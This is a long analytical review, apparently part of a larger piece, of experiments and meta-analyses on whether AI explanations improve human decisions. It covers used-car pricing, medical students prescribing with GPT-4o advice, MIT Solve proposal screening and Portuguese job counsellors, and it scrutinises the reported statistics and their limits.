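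This time people and the algorithm did better together than either did alone. On beer reviews, people working alone were 82% accurate and the algorithm 84%, but people who saw its answers and confidence reached 89%. Accuracy was 88% when the algorithm also highlighted the words behind its answer. Explanations brought no significant improvement on the other two tasks either, even though people could now improve on the algorithm's accuracy.

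On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining only the algorithm's chosen answer made people more accurate when the algorithm was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, the explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the algorithm was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the algorithm's mistakes on book reviews were easy for most people to see, so participants may have learned to rely on it less.

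They also tried explaining the runner-up answer whenever the algorithm's confidence was low. People then followed the algorithm less in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Still, on LSAT questions, 63% of participants who saw the best version of these explanations called the algorithm's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence.

### The pooled evidence

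Schemmer and colleagues published an early meta-analysis in 2022, before their hotel-review experiment. It covers nine articles by Haag's count. Haag describes its result as positive, while Mishra and colleagues cite it for finding that explanations add nothing to predictions alone. Both descriptions are accurate, because the positive result came from comparing decisions made with explained predictions to decisions made with no help.

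Haag's meta-analysis covers 27 articles. In its comparison with bare predictions, which includes 7,706 participants, explanations had an average benefit of 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points. On that scale, the average benefit would be about one percentage point, and the top of the interval just under two.

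Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear assignment to groups or selective reporting. The average benefit was 0.28 in high-risk studies and 0.05 in low-risk studies, and the low-risk figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations by example. The analysis covers only tasks with right and wrong answers, so it leaves out experiments in which people estimate a number, such as an age.

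More studies have compared people and AI working together with whichever of them is better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled over 100 experiments and found that combinations did 0.23 standard deviations worse on average. Combinations beat the better of the two when that was the human, and did worse when it was the AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update as new studies appear, puts the shortfall at 0.35. A benefit of 0.09 is much too small to close gaps of that size, though neither figure isolates the effect of explanations.

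*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that this pessimistic picture comes from paying too little attention to what people learn. Green and Chen's results offer some support. People who estimated each defendant's risk before seeing the algorithm's score made better first estimates (0.772) than people who never saw a score (0.750), apparently because they had learned from the scores on earlier cases, even though those scores came without explanations.

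### A small gain in 2026

The used-car study by Mishra and colleagues, from November 2026, is one of the more encouraging recent results. People saw photographs, specifications and an asking price from a German car site, and decided whether the price was reasonable. Three car experts had decided the correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 judged each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both. Everyone saw the combined judgement, and half also saw the two separate ones. Half of each of these two groups also saw written explanations for the judgements they were shown. Each of the four resulting groups had 60 people, and each person judged 16 cars.

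| Judgements shown | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Combined only | 61.8% | 63.9% |
| Combined and separate | 63.1% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised accuracy by 2.1 points in the first row and 3.8 in the second. Overall, they raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. This result was significant on a preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.025), but the two-sided 95% interval for the change in odds runs from zero to 33%. The average gain of 2.9 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation, nearly three times Haag's estimate. The experiment was too small to detect a gain of that size reliably, and significant results from such experiments tend to overstate the true effect. The result is quite compatible with a true benefit of one point.

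Most of the gain came from cases where the AI was right. With explanations, people followed its right answers 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% without. They corrected 37.7% of its wrong answers when they had explanations and 40.0% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even the best group, which was right 66.9% of the time, would have done better by always following the AI, which was right 75% of the time.

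Showing the separate judgements had a clearer drawback. When the photographs and the specifications led to the same answer, people who could see this followed right answers more often (80.0% against 70.8%) but corrected fewer wrong ones (25.0% against 37.5%). They apparently took the agreement as a sign that the AI was right. But both judgements came from the same model, and the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the two agreed. Seeing the judgements disagree had almost no effect.

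### What an average near zero can hide

An explanation can leave average accuracy unchanged because it has no effect on what people do, or because it improves some decisions and makes others worse. The first seems to have happened in the reoffending and income experiment, where Alufaisan and colleagues found no sign that explanations changed how often people followed the model, whether it was right or wrong. With the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations improved some decisions and made others worse.

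Lai and Tan's heatmap shows how large the hidden effects can be. It made people follow right predictions 14.3 percentage points more often and correct wrong ones 14.1 points less often. If it changed people's behaviour by the same amounts whatever the model's accuracy, their own accuracy would change as follows:

| Model's accuracy | Effect of the heatmap on people's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 87% (the actual figure) | +10.6 points |
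| 65% | +4.4 points |
| 50% | +0.1 points |
| 35% | −4.2 points |

With a 50% accurate model, the heatmap would change about one decision in seven without changing average accuracy, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would conclude that it did nothing. Researchers often choose cases so that the algorithm is wrong unusually often, as Schemmer and colleagues did with their hotel reviews, and this pushes the measured average effect towards zero or below it.

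Opposite effects can also cancel out between experiments. Haag estimates that about half of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Five of the 68 comparisons account for most of these differences, and without those five the figure falls to 15%. This suggests that most experiments found similar, small effects on overall accuracy, although removing the most extreme results will always make the rest look more alike. The larger opposite effects are more likely to occur within experiments, where explanations may change accuracy in one direction when the prediction is right and in the other when it is wrong. A meta-analysis of overall accuracy cannot detect these effects.

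### Green's case against relying on human oversight

The distinction matters for governments, which often keep a person in charge of a decision to catch the algorithm's mistakes. Ben Green, who ran the pretrial experiment with Chen, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for such oversight (*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green, 2022). Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of important decisions that agencies make using facial recognition.

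Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask. Second, as a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look safe and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for errors onto the officials who use the algorithms.

Explanations are an obvious remedy to propose, since an official who knows why a score is high might notice when the reasons are bad. Green and Chen had already tested this. Explanations did not make people's estimates more accurate, and people in every group, including those given explanations, were unable to judge how accurate the algorithm was. On that evidence, adding an explanation would not make an official a dependable check on the algorithm.

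The later positive results do little to weaken this argument because they are mostly about average accuracy. Haag's 0.09 could come from people catching more errors, following more good advice, or both. In the used-car study, the gain came mainly from following good advice. The best counterexample is from Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that varied counterfactuals helped when the model was wrong, but this was one significant result out of four, which is too little to base a policy on.

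Alufaisan and colleagues found that people followed the model significantly more often when it was right than when it was wrong, with or without an explanation, which suggests that people can spot some of its errors. In the beer-review experiment, people who saw the algorithm's confidence did better than both the algorithm and people working alone. Human review can therefore improve on the algorithm when people know as much as it does. Nearly all of these participants were members of the public doing short online tasks, and Green and Chen caution that judges and loan officers may behave differently. A judge has more training and may know things about the case that the algorithm does not, but also has more cases to get through.

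Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, the agency would have to publish evidence that the algorithm improves officials' decisions and that their oversight of it works, and then obtain public approval. If the algorithm gives explanations, it may be fairly easy to show that it improves decisions, since people with explained predictions clearly do better than people with no help. It would be much harder to show that oversight works, because people who saw explanations in the used-car study still failed to correct more than six in ten of the AI's mistakes.

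## Explanations that persuade whether the prediction is right or wrong

Explanations can lead people to follow both right and wrong predictions more often. This would happen if explanations were about as convincing for wrong predictions as for right ones, but people took a convincing explanation as a sign that the prediction was right.

When a person explains an answer, a good explanation is a reasonable sign that the answer is accurate. Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024), cited by Khanna and colleagues, found that explanations between people helped accurate information spread more than false information, partly because people with the right answer gave richer explanations. Someone who is guessing tends to hesitate and hedge, but a language model can write as fluently in support of a wrong answer as a right one.

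### A formula for persuasion

Khanna and colleagues turned this idea into a formula. Suppose a medical student has to choose among five drugs. She gives probability p to one of them, and an AI then recommends that drug. Write μ for the AI's accuracy, and assume that its errors fall equally on the other four drugs. Her new probability, P, is given by

$$\frac{P}{1-P}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\mu}{(1-\mu)/4}\times e^{\lambda q}$$

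The AI in their experiment was right about 73% of the time, which makes the middle factor 0.73 ÷ 0.0675, or 10.8. A student who follows the rules of probability multiplies her odds only by 10.8. The last factor, exp(λq), is the extra weight an explanation adds, where q is how good the explanation seems to her, on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is how strongly she responds to good explanations.

Suppose she gives 60% to drug A and 10% to each of the others, the AI recommends drug B, and the explanation doubles the odds.

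| | Drug A (her first choice) | Drug B (the AI's choice) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 60% | 10% |
| After a bare recommendation | 30% | 55% |
| After an explained recommendation | 20% | 71% |

If B is the right drug, the explanation has added 16 points to the right answer, and if A is right, it has taken away about 11. The student does the same thing in both cases because she can't tell from what she sees which drug is right.

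Khanna and colleagues assume that q averages the same for right and wrong recommendations, but this is untested because they did not ask anyone to rate the explanations. They also make λ positive, so exp(λq) is never less than 1 and even a terrible explanation cannot make a recommendation less believable. This rules out the readers designers have in mind, who become more sceptical when they notice a bad reason. Such readers may well exist, since written rationales raised both the agreement rate and the recovery rate in one experiment with law-school test questions.

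### The medical students

Khanna and colleagues recruited 257 students in their clinical years at a large teaching hospital in China. Each student answered 15 questions about which drug to prescribe, for a total of 3,855 decisions. The questions came from a bank of 817 used in Chinese medical education.

The experiment had a 2×2 design. Half of the students saw only GPT-4o's advice, and half also saw a written rationale. Within each half, some students saw a single recommended drug, while others saw two drugs with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. Each student spread 100 points over five drugs and earned more money the closer the points were to the truth. Accuracy here means the share of points on the right drug, so a student who gave it 80 points scored 80%.

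| | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 4.9 to 7.7 points, and the one for the loss from 1.8 to 8.0. Weighting the two effects by how often the AI was right and wrong gives the overall gain:

$$0.73\times 6.3-0.27\times 4.9\approx 3.3\text{ points}$$

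Students therefore averaged about 71% with explanations and 68% without. The explanations raised the average by moving students' answers closer to the AI's recommendations. A student who put all 100 points on the AI's recommendation every time would have averaged 73% without correcting any of the AI's mistakes.

The 3.3-point gain is a real benefit if the students' job is to prescribe better on average, but not if it is to catch the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, students gave few points to the right drug, and the explanations cut those by about a third. By the same weighting as before, the explanations do more harm than good if losing a point of accuracy on a wrong recommendation is more than about 3.5 times as bad as losing one on a right recommendation.

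An undated version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox* by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, also gives the students' accuracy before they saw any advice, so readers can separate the recommendation's effect from the explanation's.

| Student's first choice | AI | Before advice | After bare advice | After explained advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 85.6% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
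| Right | Wrong | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The third row covers the cases where the student's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, which the averages suggest were about three in ten of the AI's errors. To make a productive override, the student only had to keep her first answer. The recommendation alone cut the points on the right drug from 79.9 to 35.7, and adding the explanation cut them by another 14.4, about a third as much.

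When students started out wrong and the AI was right (second row), explanations added almost 14 points to the right answer. The average rose because these cases were more common than those in the third row.

The two versions of the paper report the main result differently. In the undated version, the abstract reports changes of +4.3 and −4.6 points, but the table gives +6.3 and −4.9, the same as in the December 2025 version. The abstract's figures are probably left over from an earlier analysis. They imply a net gain of 1.9 points, while that version's introduction gives 3.2.

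### How much students trusted the advice

Khanna and colleagues also worked out how accurate the AI would have to be to justify each student's change of mind. For example, a student who starts with 20% on every drug and moves to 84% on the recommended one is treating the AI as 84% accurate.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Implied accuracy when the AI was right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
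| Implied accuracy when the AI was wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

Students who saw no explanation treated the AI as 10.9 points more accurate than it was, while those who saw one treated it as 15.2 points more accurate in the same cases. Khanna and colleagues stress the second figure, but the explanations account for only the 4.3-point difference. When the AI was wrong, explanations added 3.4 points, with a standard error of about 2.3. The two increases are similar, as the formula predicts, but the second is too uncertain to rule out a large difference between them.

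It is also unclear how much of this was the students' mistake, because the instructions told them only that the AI was more than 70% accurate. Assuming 80% accuracy was consistent with what they had been told.

Explanations also made students more certain when the AI was wrong. Khanna and colleagues measured certainty by summing the squares of a student's five probabilities, which gives 0.2 if she considers all five drugs equally likely and 1 if she puts all the probability on one. Explanations raised this score from 0.840 to 0.886 when the AI was wrong and from 0.890 to 0.922 when it was right. In a hospital, a doctor who feels certain is less likely to order another test or ask a colleague.

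Some of the extra trust may come from expecting an explanation. Before receiving each piece of advice, the students predicted how much it would sharpen their beliefs, and those in the explanation groups predicted a slightly larger effect. They had not yet read the explanation for that case, although they had read earlier ones.

The paper's evidence that explanations made students less discerning is weaker. Students changed their probabilities more after wrong advice than after right advice, and explanations widened this gap. But wrong advice is more likely to differ from what a student already thinks, which leaves more room to change. The gap could therefore widen even if explanations led students to give all advice more weight, to the same degree.

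### Adding probabilities

Khanna and colleagues found that students who saw an AI's uncertainty, shown as "70% and 30%", were more vulnerable to misleading explanations. The researchers had expected the percentages to protect students, and designers often hope that showing uncertainty will keep people from trusting an AI too much.

| Advice shown | AI right, without → with explanation | AI wrong, without → with explanation |
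|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0% → 95.6% | 10.4% → 7.3% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% → 91.7% | 18.2% → 11.6% |

When the AI was wrong, students who saw probabilities did 6.6 points worse with explanations than without, and students who saw a single drug did 3.1 points worse. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a probability leaves students with some doubt, which a persuasive explanation then removes.

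The evidence for a larger harm is weak. The difference of 3.5 points has a standard error of about 3.2, so it could easily be due to chance. Explanations also removed roughly a third of the points on the right drug in both formats, and students who saw probabilities had more points there to begin with.

The students who saw the probabilities had more to lose because, without explanations, they gave the right drug 7.8 points more often than the other students when the AI was wrong. The probabilities may have helped because the second drug on the screen was sometimes the right one. With explanations, this advantage shrank to 4.3 points. A designer worried about wrong advice would still do better to show the probabilities, although this lowers accuracy by about 4 points when the advice is right.

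### Competence and confidence

Khanna and colleagues then divided the students by competence (how accurate their first answers were) and confidence (how heavily they concentrated their points before getting the advice).

| Competence | Confidence | Effect when AI right | Effect when AI wrong | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | +5.0 | −5.9 | +2.1 |
| High | Low | +3.6 | −12.4 | −0.7 |
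| Low | High | +14.9 | −3.7 | +9.9 |
| Low | Low | +4.8 | −3.0 | +2.7 |

(The net effects weight the other two columns at 73% and 27%. The paper prints +2.3 for the first row, which does not match its own figures.)

The students who gained most were confident but less competent. They often held a wrong answer firmly, and the explanations persuaded them to give it up. The students who lost most from wrong advice were competent but unsure of themselves. When the AI was wrong, they stayed with the right drug 22.4% of the time without explanations and only 10.0% of the time with them.

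Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations help doctors whose confidence is unjustified and harm competent doctors who have sensible doubts. There is good evidence of a large gain for confident, less competent students, but the evidence of net harm to competent, unsure students is weak, because the estimate of −0.7 has a standard error of about 1.9. In the undated version, this group has a net gain of 1.0.

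The pattern also arises partly because less competent students had little accuracy to lose. When the AI was wrong and they had no explanation, they gave the right drug only about 10% of the time. Any source of persuasion, good or bad, will reduce accuracy more among people who would otherwise have been right.

Khanna and colleagues expect busy practising doctors to be more easily persuaded than students, but they did not test any. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and laypeople looked at images of skin, and reports that explanations may do more harm than good in some situations.

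### The simulated value of selective explanations

If explanations help some students more than others, showing them selectively might be better. Khanna and colleagues simulated this, assuming 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 for each error. They estimated that explaining every recommendation would be worth $1.82 billion a year, and that explaining only to less competent doctors would be worth $2.59 billion.

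These dollar figures are wrong by a factor of about 100. A gain of 3.3 percentage points on 500 million diagnoses would prevent 16.5 million errors, which at $11,000 each comes to about $180 billion. That figure isn't reliable either, because it holds only if results from an exam exercise with Chinese students predict the accuracy of diagnoses around the world.

A more serious problem with the comparison between the two policies is that the $2.59 billion is based on a gain of 4.7 points among only the less competent half of the students. The other half would see no explanations under the selective policy and gain nothing, so the average gain across all students would be about 2.3 points, less than the 3.3 points from explaining every recommendation.

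The same problem seems to affect a policy of showing explanations only when the AI is highly confident. The estimated gain of 4.4 points applies only to the 52% of cases in which students would see an explanation. The AI's confidence also barely predicted its accuracy, since the AI was right in 74.4% of those cases and 73.4% overall. The experiment may still justify selective explanations where following wrong advice is especially harmful, but it does not show that they would raise average accuracy.

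### Screening proposals at MIT

Many decisions, unlike exam questions, involve matters of opinion. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied how 228 people screened 48 proposals for improving health care, all real applications to MIT Solve, an organisation that funds social entrepreneurs. They made 3,002 decisions, either without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, or with a recommendation and a written rationale.

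*The Narrative AI Advantage*, an earlier draft by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes the procedure. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of the three conditions. An on-screen timer counted down from two and a half minutes. A proposal had to meet five criteria. Three were factual, such as whether the applicants had at least a prototype, and two were matters of opinion, such as whether the proposal was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time.

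In 54% of cases, screeners who worked without AI made the same decision as GPT-4. Agreement rose to 73% when screeners saw only GPT-4's recommendation and to 75% when they also saw its rationale. Adding the rationale made little difference overall, but a larger one in part of the data.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Passed without AI | Passed with bare recommendation | Passed with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
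| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Fail on a matter of opinion | 76% | 56% | 45% |

Rationales made a clear difference only when GPT-4 rejected a proposal on subjective grounds. In those cases, screeners were about 12 percentage points more likely to reject the proposal when they saw a rationale than when they saw only the recommendation. The effect was similar for experts and non-experts.

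More agreement did not lead to better decisions. In the earlier draft by Lane and colleagues, outside reviewers judged that screeners given recommendations without rationales selected better proposals than either of the other groups. In the 2025 paper, both groups with AI did better than the group without it, but adding rationales to the recommendations brought no further improvement.

A 2026 version, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), puts more emphasis on the harm. It reports that rationales "substantially" increased false negatives (proposals that screeners rejected but an independent expert panel would have advanced). The researchers say that rationales suppress productive overrides by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification", meaning that people read the reasons instead of checking the proposal.

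That explanation is plausible, but an increase in false negatives alone doesn't establish it. According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the technology firm Okoone, rationales also reduced false positives, the weak proposals that screeners let through. In the earlier draft, screeners rejected 32% of proposals without AI, 38% with bare recommendations and 43% with rationales. People who reject more proposals will generally reject more good ones and pass fewer bad ones, even if they are just as able to tell them apart. Neither Wright nor Okoone gives the size of the two changes, so we can't tell whether rationales made screeners' judgement poorer or just made them stricter.

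Wright also calls the screeners "experienced evaluators", but fewer than a third of them were. The earlier draft reports 72 experts and 156 non-experts, 113 of whom were business undergraduates.

The findings on overrides in the earlier draft are more hopeful. Lane and colleagues recorded mouse clicks in three of the four sessions to measure how closely screeners engaged with each proposal. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on a factual criterion and gave a rationale, screeners who clicked more were more likely to pass it anyway. For every 2.7-fold increase in clicks, the odds of passing rose by about a third relative to the pattern among screeners without AI. Lane and colleagues report no such pattern on matters of opinion, where rationales had the most influence.

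The two accounts are compatible, because a rationale may lead most people to stop checking while giving the few who continue a specific claim to dispute. But the clicks are weak evidence that closer engagement causes overrides, since someone who already disagrees with GPT-4 may click around looking for a reason to pass the proposal. The analysis of clicks also counts overrides that replaced a good decision with a bad one, so it cannot show whether the engaged screeners were catching errors.

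### Persuasion without a comparison group

In the screening experiment, AI raised agreement by 21 points, but the rationales accounted for only 2 of them. One group saw recommendations without rationales, which made it possible to measure the rationales' effect separately.

In a 2026 trial with 50 analysts, an AI agent argued for a choice that the researchers had assigned at random, and 86% followed it. Because the choice was random, its merits are unlikely to explain such a high figure. But the trial had no group in which the agent simply named the choice, so nobody can tell how many analysts would have followed it without the argument.

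### More and less persuasive wording

If explanations mislead by persuading, more persuasive wording should mislead people more. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Half predicted whether someone's income was above a threshold, and the other half whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

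The researchers used only cases in which GPT-4o made the same prediction whichever style they asked for. The explanations were also similar in length and difficulty. Each person judged 20 cases and found out after each one whether the answer was right.

Marusich and colleagues expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. The results did not support either hypothesis. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI significantly more often than predictions without explanations did, but extremely persuasive ones did not. The researchers suggest that people may have found the extreme style unconvincing. This is plausible because it included exaggerated and manipulative language.

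An explanation can increase people's reliance on a prediction without sounding like advertising. A plain account of why a student will probably fail may be more persuasive than an emphatic one, so a company would not necessarily make its explanations safer by removing all the sales talk.

Marusich and colleagues analyzed right and wrong predictions separately and found that much of the extra reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong. This could explain why accuracy stayed the same, since gains on right predictions and losses on wrong ones can cancel out.

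People with bare predictions were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, although the researchers had not planned this analysis. About 30% of people with bare predictions and 31% of those with neutral explanations were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23% and 24% in the two groups given persuasive explanations. With 80 people in each group, these differences were not statistically significant.

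## When an explanation highlights a feature on which the person believes the opposite

Explanations can also provoke disagreement. Suppose a counsellor believes that a college degree helps people find work, but sees "college" on the list of features that raised a candidate's risk of long-term unemployment. She may then reject a prediction she would otherwise have accepted. That would help if the prediction were wrong, but counsellors in the job-centre experiment by Wan and colleagues made less accurate decisions when the explanation listed a degree as a reason for high risk.

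The experiment is unusually realistic because professionals assessed real candidates and the researchers later found out who had stayed out of work. But its design does not rule out other explanations of the result.

### How a clash of beliefs could make decisions worse

Trust in an algorithm, or aversion to it, changes slowly, so it cannot explain why a counsellor rejects one prediction and accepts another half an hour later. Wan and colleagues argue that her choice depends on how two sets of beliefs apply to each case. One set is her own, such as the belief that graduates find work quickly. The other is her beliefs about how the algorithm makes predictions, which she can form without any explanation, for example by noticing that it often rates graduates as "high".

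A belief conflict arises when a person thinks a feature affects the prediction in one direction and the explanation suggests the opposite. For example, a counsellor may think a degree lowers the risk, while the algorithm appears to treat it as raising the risk. Wan and colleagues call this a "duet of representations".

An explanation makes the conflict easier to notice, because it lists "college" as one of only six items. According to the theory, the counsellor focuses on the item she disagrees with and pays less attention to other facts about the candidate. She then gives that cause too much weight, which Wan and colleagues call causal overattribution. Dealing with the conflict also takes mental effort that she could have spent on the rest of the case.

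The list gives no reason why a degree should raise the risk. *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a linguistic analysis of letters from the Swedish employment service, points out that people who read a bare list of factors fill in the missing reasoning from what they already know. An 80-year-old whose doctor recommends a flu vaccination "due to your age" can easily do this, but a counsellor who reads that a degree raises the risk of unemployment has to find a reason for something she thinks is false.

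Each step is plausible, but the experiment did not test the steps separately. Wan and colleagues knew which features were on the list and whether the final assessment was right. They did not measure what the counsellors looked at or how much weight the counsellors gave each feature.

### Six job centres in Portugal

The experiment took place in Portugal's public employment service. Counsellors there use the risk levels to decide who gets help such as retraining, work on a CV or job-search training, according to *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022). *Predicting, explaining, and understanding risk of long-term unemployment* (2018), by Martínez de Rituerto de Troya, Chen and colleagues, describes an earlier project with the same service. Some counsellors interviewed for that project said they ignored the existing risk report because they didn't understand it, which suggests why explanations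 seemed worth adding.

From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors at six job centres used a new algorithm to assess people who had just registered as unemployed. The 79 counsellors at three of the centres saw SHAP explanations, while the 77 at the other three saw only the risk level and the probability score. Wan and colleagues randomly assigned whole centres because they had no technical way to assign counsellors individually. Within each centre, candidates went to whichever counsellor was available.

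A prediction of "high" risk came with the six features that had raised the risk most, "low" with the six that had lowered it most, and "medium" with three of each. Counsellors also rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. Internal rules required counsellors in both groups to look at an older model's assessment as well (Wan et al., 2022).

The researchers collected the outcomes in December 2021, well over a year after the last candidates had registered. They counted "high" as a prediction of long-term unemployment, and "medium" and "low" as predictions that the candidate would avoid it. A counsellor who changed "high" to either of the other levels therefore overrode the prediction.

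### How the researchers identified the conflict

Wan and colleagues inferred the counsellors' beliefs using LASSO, a form of regression that keeps only the most useful features. LASSO chooses the coefficients β that minimise

$$L(\beta)+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

L measures how badly the coefficients fit the data. The second term penalizes the size of the coefficients, which pushes weak ones to exactly zero. A larger λ removes more features. The researchers chose λ by cross-validation. They fitted the model on nine-tenths of the data, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until each tenth had served as the test.

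The researchers ran two of these regressions. One estimated which features made the algorithm more likely to predict long-term unemployment, and the other which features made counsellors more likely to lower, keep or raise the algorithm's assessment. Both used data only from the centres without explanations, so the explanations could not have affected the beliefs the researchers were trying to find.

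Each regression kept nine features, and only two features appeared in both.

| Feature | Algorithm predicts long-term unemployment | Counsellor lowers the assessment | Counsellor raises the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| College degree | +0.127 | +0.464 | −0.389 |
| Age | +0.133 | −0.001 | −0.004 |

The algorithm was more likely to predict long-term unemployment for college graduates, but counsellors were more likely to lower graduates' assessed risk. Age had almost no effect on whether counsellors changed an assessment, so a college education was the only feature on which the researchers found a conflict.

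College had the largest coefficient in the counsellors' regression but was the weakest of the five yes-or-no features in the algorithm's. The algorithm's coefficient for receiving a social integration subsidy, a form of income support, was 1.163, about nine times as large as its coefficient for college.

Lowering an assessment is also different from believing the opposite. A counsellor who thinks a degree makes no difference would lower the assessments of graduates if she thought the algorithm was marking them up. So would one who thinks a degree raises the risk slightly, but less than the algorithm implies. The subsidy shows that this is a real possibility. In their 2022 analysis, Wan and colleagues found that counsellors' final assessments were higher for people who received it, yet counsellors also tended to lower the algorithm's assessments of these people. They may have agreed that the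 subsidy was a bad sign and thought that the algorithm exaggerated it. (The evidence for agreement is itself weak, because counsellors saw the algorithm's assessment before giving their own.)

The older model may also explain the pattern. If it gave graduates lower risk levels than the new model, counsellors who trusted it would have lowered the new model's assessments of them whatever they thought about degrees. The regression also pools all the counsellors in the comparison group, so it cannot show how many of them held the belief or whether those at the other three centres shared it.

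Researchers can ask for people's views directly. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026), caseworkers in the Swiss canton of Fribourg predicted how long each job seeker would be unemployed, and some of the caseworkers then saw an algorithm's prediction. This method records where a caseworker initially disagreed with the algorithm about a job seeker, but a researcher studying belief conflict would also need to ask about particular features. The experiment did not test explanations.

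### What happened to accuracy

The main analysis covers 5,728 "high" predictions. Wan and colleagues estimated

$$\text{accuracy}=\gamma_0+\gamma_1E+\gamma_2C+\gamma_3(E\times C)+\gamma_4\,\text{score}+\text{quarter}$$

E is 1 at centres with explanations and 0 elsewhere. C is 1 if college was among the six features. The researchers also worked out the six features for the comparison group, whose counsellors never saw them, to compare similar candidates in both groups. The risk score adjusts for how confident the algorithm was, and the last term adjusts for the quarter in which the candidate registered.

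When college was not on the list, counsellors with explanations were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those without (standard error 1.5). When college was on the list, the difference was 10.4 points larger (standard error 3.0), for a total of 13.9 points.

A second regression separates the predictions that counsellors kept from the ones they changed. Adding its coefficients gives the difference between centres with and without explanations in each situation.

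| What the counsellor did | College not listed | College listed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept "high" | −2.4 points | −7.3 points |
| Changed it | +2.3 points | −19.2 points |

The −7.3 is the sum of −2.4 for explanations in general and −4.9 for college being on the list. The −19.2 also includes 4.7 for overriding a prediction that came with an explanation and −16.6 for doing so when college was listed. The harm was therefore mostly in overrides made when the explanation listed college. The +2.3 for overrides made when it did not is small enough to be due to chance.

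The same coefficients show how much less often counsellors were right when they changed a prediction than when they kept one.

| Feature list | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| College not listed | −43.3 points | −38.6 points |
| College listed | −15.6 points | −27.5 points |

Without explanations, overrides were right 15.6 points less often than kept predictions for graduates, and 43.3 points less often for other candidates. Kept predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so overrides were much more accurate for graduates. Counsellors therefore seem to have been fairly good at picking out the graduates who would find work. With explanations, the gap for graduates widened to 27.5 points, so counsellors lost part of that advantage.

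These gaps are between different candidates, so they do not show what would have happened if a counsellor had kept a prediction she changed. Wan and colleagues also do not report the accuracy levels needed to check whether productive overrides outnumbered harmful ones.

### Whether counsellors overrode more often

Wan and colleagues don't report how often counsellors in either group changed a prediction, but we can make a rough inference from their estimates. If counsellors overrode the same share of these predictions with and without explanations, the overall drop of 13.9 points would be a weighted average of the drops when they kept the prediction (7.3) and when they changed it (19.2). That would require them to have changed about 55% of these predictions. Unless overrides were that common, the explanations must have made them more frequent. This is approximate because the regressions also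 adjust for the risk score and the quarter.

In an invented example of what may have happened, each group has 100 graduates rated "high", of whom 62 stay out of work for a year and 38 do not. The numbers are close to the estimated effects.

| Counsellor's decision and candidate's outcome | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Kept "high", stayed out of work (right) | 51 | 37 |
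| Kept "high", found work (wrong) | 28 | 27 |
| Changed it, found work (right) | 10 | 11 |
| Changed it, stayed out of work (wrong) | 11 | 25 |
| **Right decisions** | **61** | **48** |

The explanation leads to 15 more overrides, 14 harmful and one productive. The agreement rate falls from 82% to 60%, while the recovery rate rises only from 26% to 29%. Other numbers would also fit, but they would all involve more overrides with the explanation if candidates fared equally well in both groups.

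The example also helps account for the drop in accuracy among kept predictions. A counsellor who keeps "high" is right whenever the candidate stays out of work, so an explanation can affect accuracy among kept predictions only by changing which ones she keeps. In the example, she changes 14 more of the correct predictions, so a larger share of those she keeps are wrong.

If this is roughly what happened, explanations discouraged the counsellors from following correct advice, whereas they had persuaded the medical students to follow wrong advice. Warning the counsellors not to trust the algorithm too much could therefore have made their decisions worse.

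### What happened to confidence

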